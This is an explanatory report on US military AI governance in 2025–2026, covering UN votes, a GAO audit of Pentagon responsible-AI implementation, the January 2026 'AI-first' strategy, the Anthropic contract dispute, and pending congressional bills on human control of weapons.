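In November 2025, Mexico and other states asked the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to call for human oversight and control in the systems that govern nuclear weapons. The committee adopted the resolution by 115 votes to eight, with the United States voting against, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The vote is awkward for a country that had pledged human control of its own nuclear weapons and urged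 China and Russia to do the same. A government can support a practice and still dislike a particular UN text about it, but American diplomats will find it harder to press others for the pledge.

The same committee adopted its yearly resolution on autonomous weapons that month by 156 votes to five. The United States and Russia voted against it. Stop Killer Robots reported that support rose to 163 states in 2026.

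In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI. The United States had unveiled the Declaration at an earlier summit in The Hague. The A Coruña meeting came weeks after a Pentagon AI strategy that does not mention the five principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the United States and China both declined to sign the outcome document. This was a change of course for the United States, which had backed the Seoul blueprint in 2024, while China had not backed that text either.

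Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the summit, according to Capacity, and RSIS (2026) counted 40 three weeks later. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe, which made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. The text was non-binding, but its proposals were more concrete than those of the Seoul blueprint. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* cites Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, as saying this made some states uncomfortable.

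Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea, which had all endorsed the Declaration, signed anyway. They accepted further voluntary commitments that the United States would not. Bot Mutiny reported that shortly before the Geneva conference in November, the United States still largely favored leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law.

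## Whether the Pentagon follows its own principles

The Pentagon only partly follows its principles. It turned them into guidance, assigned several offices to apply them, and has completed a little over half of the tasks it set itself. But when auditors asked about ten AI projects in 2025, officials on four of them said their requirements did not match the guidance. Since January 2026, the department's leaders have also treated delay as a greater risk than imperfect AI. No public order appears to have rescinded the principles, but the department now has to weigh them against newer instructions.

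### From five principles to 64 tasks

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles in a memo and added six tenets on how the department should organize itself to apply them. The tenets cover governance, the trust of people who use AI in combat, how the department develops and buys AI, requirements for new systems, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. They are more practical than the principles and call for "real-time monitoring" of AI, for instance, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). They also call for work with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values", an aim the United States pursued two years later with the Declaration.

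In June 2022 the department published an implementation pathway, which divided the work into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", and assigned them to particular offices. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what happened next.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, sets policy and provides services such as training. The armed services, commands and agencies carry out most of the tasks and must find the staff and money themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was naming an official in each organization to lead the work. A Responsible AI Working Council, which had prepared the pathway, was supposed to help them solve problems together.

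The AI office first reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it down a level, under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

Progress has been slow. In April 2026, almost four years after the pathway appeared, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to the AI office's records. This count is a rough measure, because naming a lead official and building a testing tool each count as one task. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that the directive on the AI office's role and an instruction on AI policy were both still drafts in June 2024, which left other offices unsure who was responsible for what. The directive has since taken effect.

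GAO found that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy and its implementation guidance included the principles of GAO's own accountability framework, and accepted that these steps met an earlier recommendation.

### The legal weight of a memo, a directive and a statute

The five principles and the six tenets were both set out in memos. People who work for the secretary are expected to follow them, but a later secretary can replace either memo with another one. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the 2021 memo is "not a department instruction" but something the department "has signaled that should be implemented".

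A directive or instruction is harder to ignore because it assigns continuing duties to named offices. The Defense Innovation Board wanted the principles to have that permanence, but they have it only for weapons, through Directive 3000.09.

A statute binds the secretary too, and only Congress can change it. Congress makes much of its military policy through the annual defense authorization act, but it can also show interest in a subject without creating a duty. The GAO review, for instance, began with a request for auditors to examine the guidance, made in a Senate report that accompanied the 2025 defense bill. Such reports explain bills but are not law, and this one did not order the Pentagon to follow the guidance.

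### What the auditors found

GAO sent its survey to ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two commands and three intelligence and defense agencies. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. The table combines figures from NPR, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

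| Subject | Answers for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements | Four had none that aligned with the tenets |
| Risks in operation | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |

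The answer on requirements is probably the most serious, because contractors build to requirements, which are written statements of what a system has to do. If no requirement reflects the tenets, a contractor can deliver what the department ordered without providing the records or safeguards that the principles call for. The four projects might still be safe, since GAO asked about plans and guidance and did not test the systems. Czyz also pointed out that some projects were at an early stage.

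Three officials who work on these projects told GAO they did not know whether a system would be monitored, although the principle "Reliable" calls for testing throughout a system's life. Nobody said that a system would go unmonitored. Looking for risks is also part of following the principles, so the six teams that had found risks may have been more careful than the four that had not.

The sample is too small to show how common these problems are. The AI office had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. GAO also did not choose the ten at random, and it warned against generalizing the results to the whole department. Even in a random sample, four cases out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey does show that the problem existed in four separate parts of the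 department, and officials had little reason to invent it.

GAO's findings about the central offices do not depend on the sample. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn how other organizations were setting up oversight. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter defining its duties or how often it must meet.

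The AI office's Responsible AI Division is also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. Czyz called the division's staff "a very small number of folks" for a department-wide responsibility.

Two survey comments suggest why more staff alone would not be enough. A Marine Corps respondent said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much sensitive military work takes place. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. That makes it hard for the department to satisfy the "Traceable" principle, even if it wants to.

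GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but NPR reported that it had carried out neither by 22 October, eight days after publication. It may be slow to act on them, as an older GAO recommendation for a timeline to define and identify the department's AI workforce was still open in September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations.

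The January 2026 strategy cannot have caused most of these weaknesses, because the survey ended five months earlier. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before the change of administration.

### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth signed the new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the six-page memo, the Department of War (2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and never names the five principles. The memo has a passage on "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

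Until then, the department had used the term for how it put the five principles into practice. Hegseth instead uses it to demand that models have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and be free of company policies that limit lawful military uses. The term now mostly concerns what the Pentagon's suppliers may do rather than the Pentagon's own duties.

Several orders in the memo could affect the principles:

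- The undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026.
- The undersecretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute.
- The AI office must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.
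- The AI office must also arrange for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release.

The memo's most far-reaching provision is the board's power to waive requirements. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and testing is the core of the principle "Reliable". The memo does not exempt the five principles or Directive 3000.09 from waivers, so as worded it could allow the board to waive either one for a particular project. The board could not waive an act of Congress or release the United States from international humanitarian law. The undersecretary who sets up the board also supervises the AI office, so the same official now oversees both the work on responsible AI and the board that could waive its requirements.

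### Whether the principles are still in force

The principles most likely remain in force, because Hegseth did not rescind them. An order to align existing guidance also implies that the guidance will continue in some form. In October 2026, GAO still described responsible AI as the approach that implements the five principles, and the Pentagon accepted recommendations meant to strengthen that approach. Directive 3000.09 provides a separate basis for applying the principles to weapons.

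When two orders from the same office conflict, officials will normally follow the newer one. The wording of the principles lets officials avoid most conflicts, since a model with no company restrictions can still have good records, thorough tests and an off switch.

The 30-day target may leave enough time to check a new chatbot for drafting reports, but probably not enough for realistic tests of a model that helps plan attacks. The ban on ideological tuning could also discourage work on the "Equitable" principle. A contractor that corrects a tool for deciding promotions for bias in old personnel records might worry that an official will call the correction ideological.

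Later guidance has not resolved whether the 2020 principles still have priority. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that gives contracting staff templates for buying "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral language models. The guidance implements an order from President Trump and a White House memo, not the five principles. However, it requires the department to obtain enough information from contractors to judge whether a model complies, which may produce some of the records that the "Traceable" principle calls for.

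### The contract clause and the dispute with Anthropic

AI vendors often have usage policies that forbid certain applications. The "any lawful use" clause is meant to stop those policies from limiting the military. Its supporters can reasonably argue that a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier objects to a lawful mission, and that a company's managers are not accountable to voters for military decisions.

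The best-known dispute over such limits involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company refused to remove safety guardrails from its systems, according to Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons*. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reports.

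The Pentagon's position in this dispute does not break any of the five principles, since none of them gives suppliers a say over how the military uses their products. But company policies had been an outside check, and without them the department depends more on its own rules for questions the law does not address. The uncertainty over the principles therefore matters more than it did in 2020, when the Pentagon adopted them partly to win back companies that had doubts about military work.

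### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race the United States could lose through slow procedures. In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The strategy says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

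The argument for fielding AI quickly is serious. Models improve so fast that a year-long review may approve a system that is already out of date, which endangers soldiers if the enemy has better tools. Hegseth also expects fast fielding to improve the software, because operators can report faults within days and developers can correct them. The previous administration wanted rapid adoption too. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* counts the new strategy as the third of its kind in four years.

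Critics reply that legality is a lower standard than the one the Pentagon had set itself. Defense One argues that the contract clause holds AI only to the legal standard for force in general, which is lower than the standard of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own phrase, in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The strategy does not revoke the higher standard, so Defense One expects commanders to interpret it in different ways or ignore it.

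The critics are right about the standard, but the clause alone does not lower it. The clause limits what a company can forbid. Commanders must still follow internal policy, which can allow fewer uses than a contract that permits every lawful use. The danger to the higher standard comes from the other orders, which let officials waive or rewrite that policy.

The two sides also disagree about whether caution slows adoption. The 2022 pathway presented responsible AI as a way to speed it up, on the theory that people use tools they trust. This seems plausible for systems that people can choose to ignore, such as software that suggests targets to an analyst. Hegseth's argument is most convincing for office software, where users can usually notice and correct a mistake, and weakest for weapons, where learning from failure in the field can get people killed.

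Cuts to testing would make that kind of learning more dangerous. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Senator Schiff's bill and the defense authorization act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 8 June 2026 that would make the principles legally binding for weapons. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or attack targets. It would require AI in these weapons to be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 pathway, from design through use.

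The bill refers to both documents "as in effect on January 1, 2025". A secretary could still revise the department's policy by publishing the change 30 days in advance, but the weapons would have to satisfy the January 2025 version. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive this requirement because it has no authority to waive statutory requirements.

Other provisions of the bill are more specific than the principles. It would hold a named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack, however much the AI had contributed. It would require records of how weapons selected targets and clear procedures for operators to shut them down. A drone that lost contact with its operators would not be allowed to choose new targets. The bill would also require continuous monitoring, which three of the officials in GAO's survey could not promise.

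The bill's requirement to be consistent with the principles applies only to weapons, so it would not cover software for promotions, payroll or maintenance. The bill would also write the vague parts of the principles into law, and in practice the Pentagon would often decide what they mean.

The Senate referred S. 4697 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it, and the bill has shown no sign of progress since. Two days later the committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, which mostly follows a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft calls for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, means to stop a weapon, records of target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also put the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and forbid the use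 of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Much of this matches the substance of the "Responsible", "Traceable", "Reliable" and "Governable" principles, and it has a better chance of becoming law than S. 4697 because the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

In July, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a separate bill to keep the final decision on lethal force with humans, Axios reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defense act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compares it with the Senate committee's draft. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of these requirements can bind the Pentagon.
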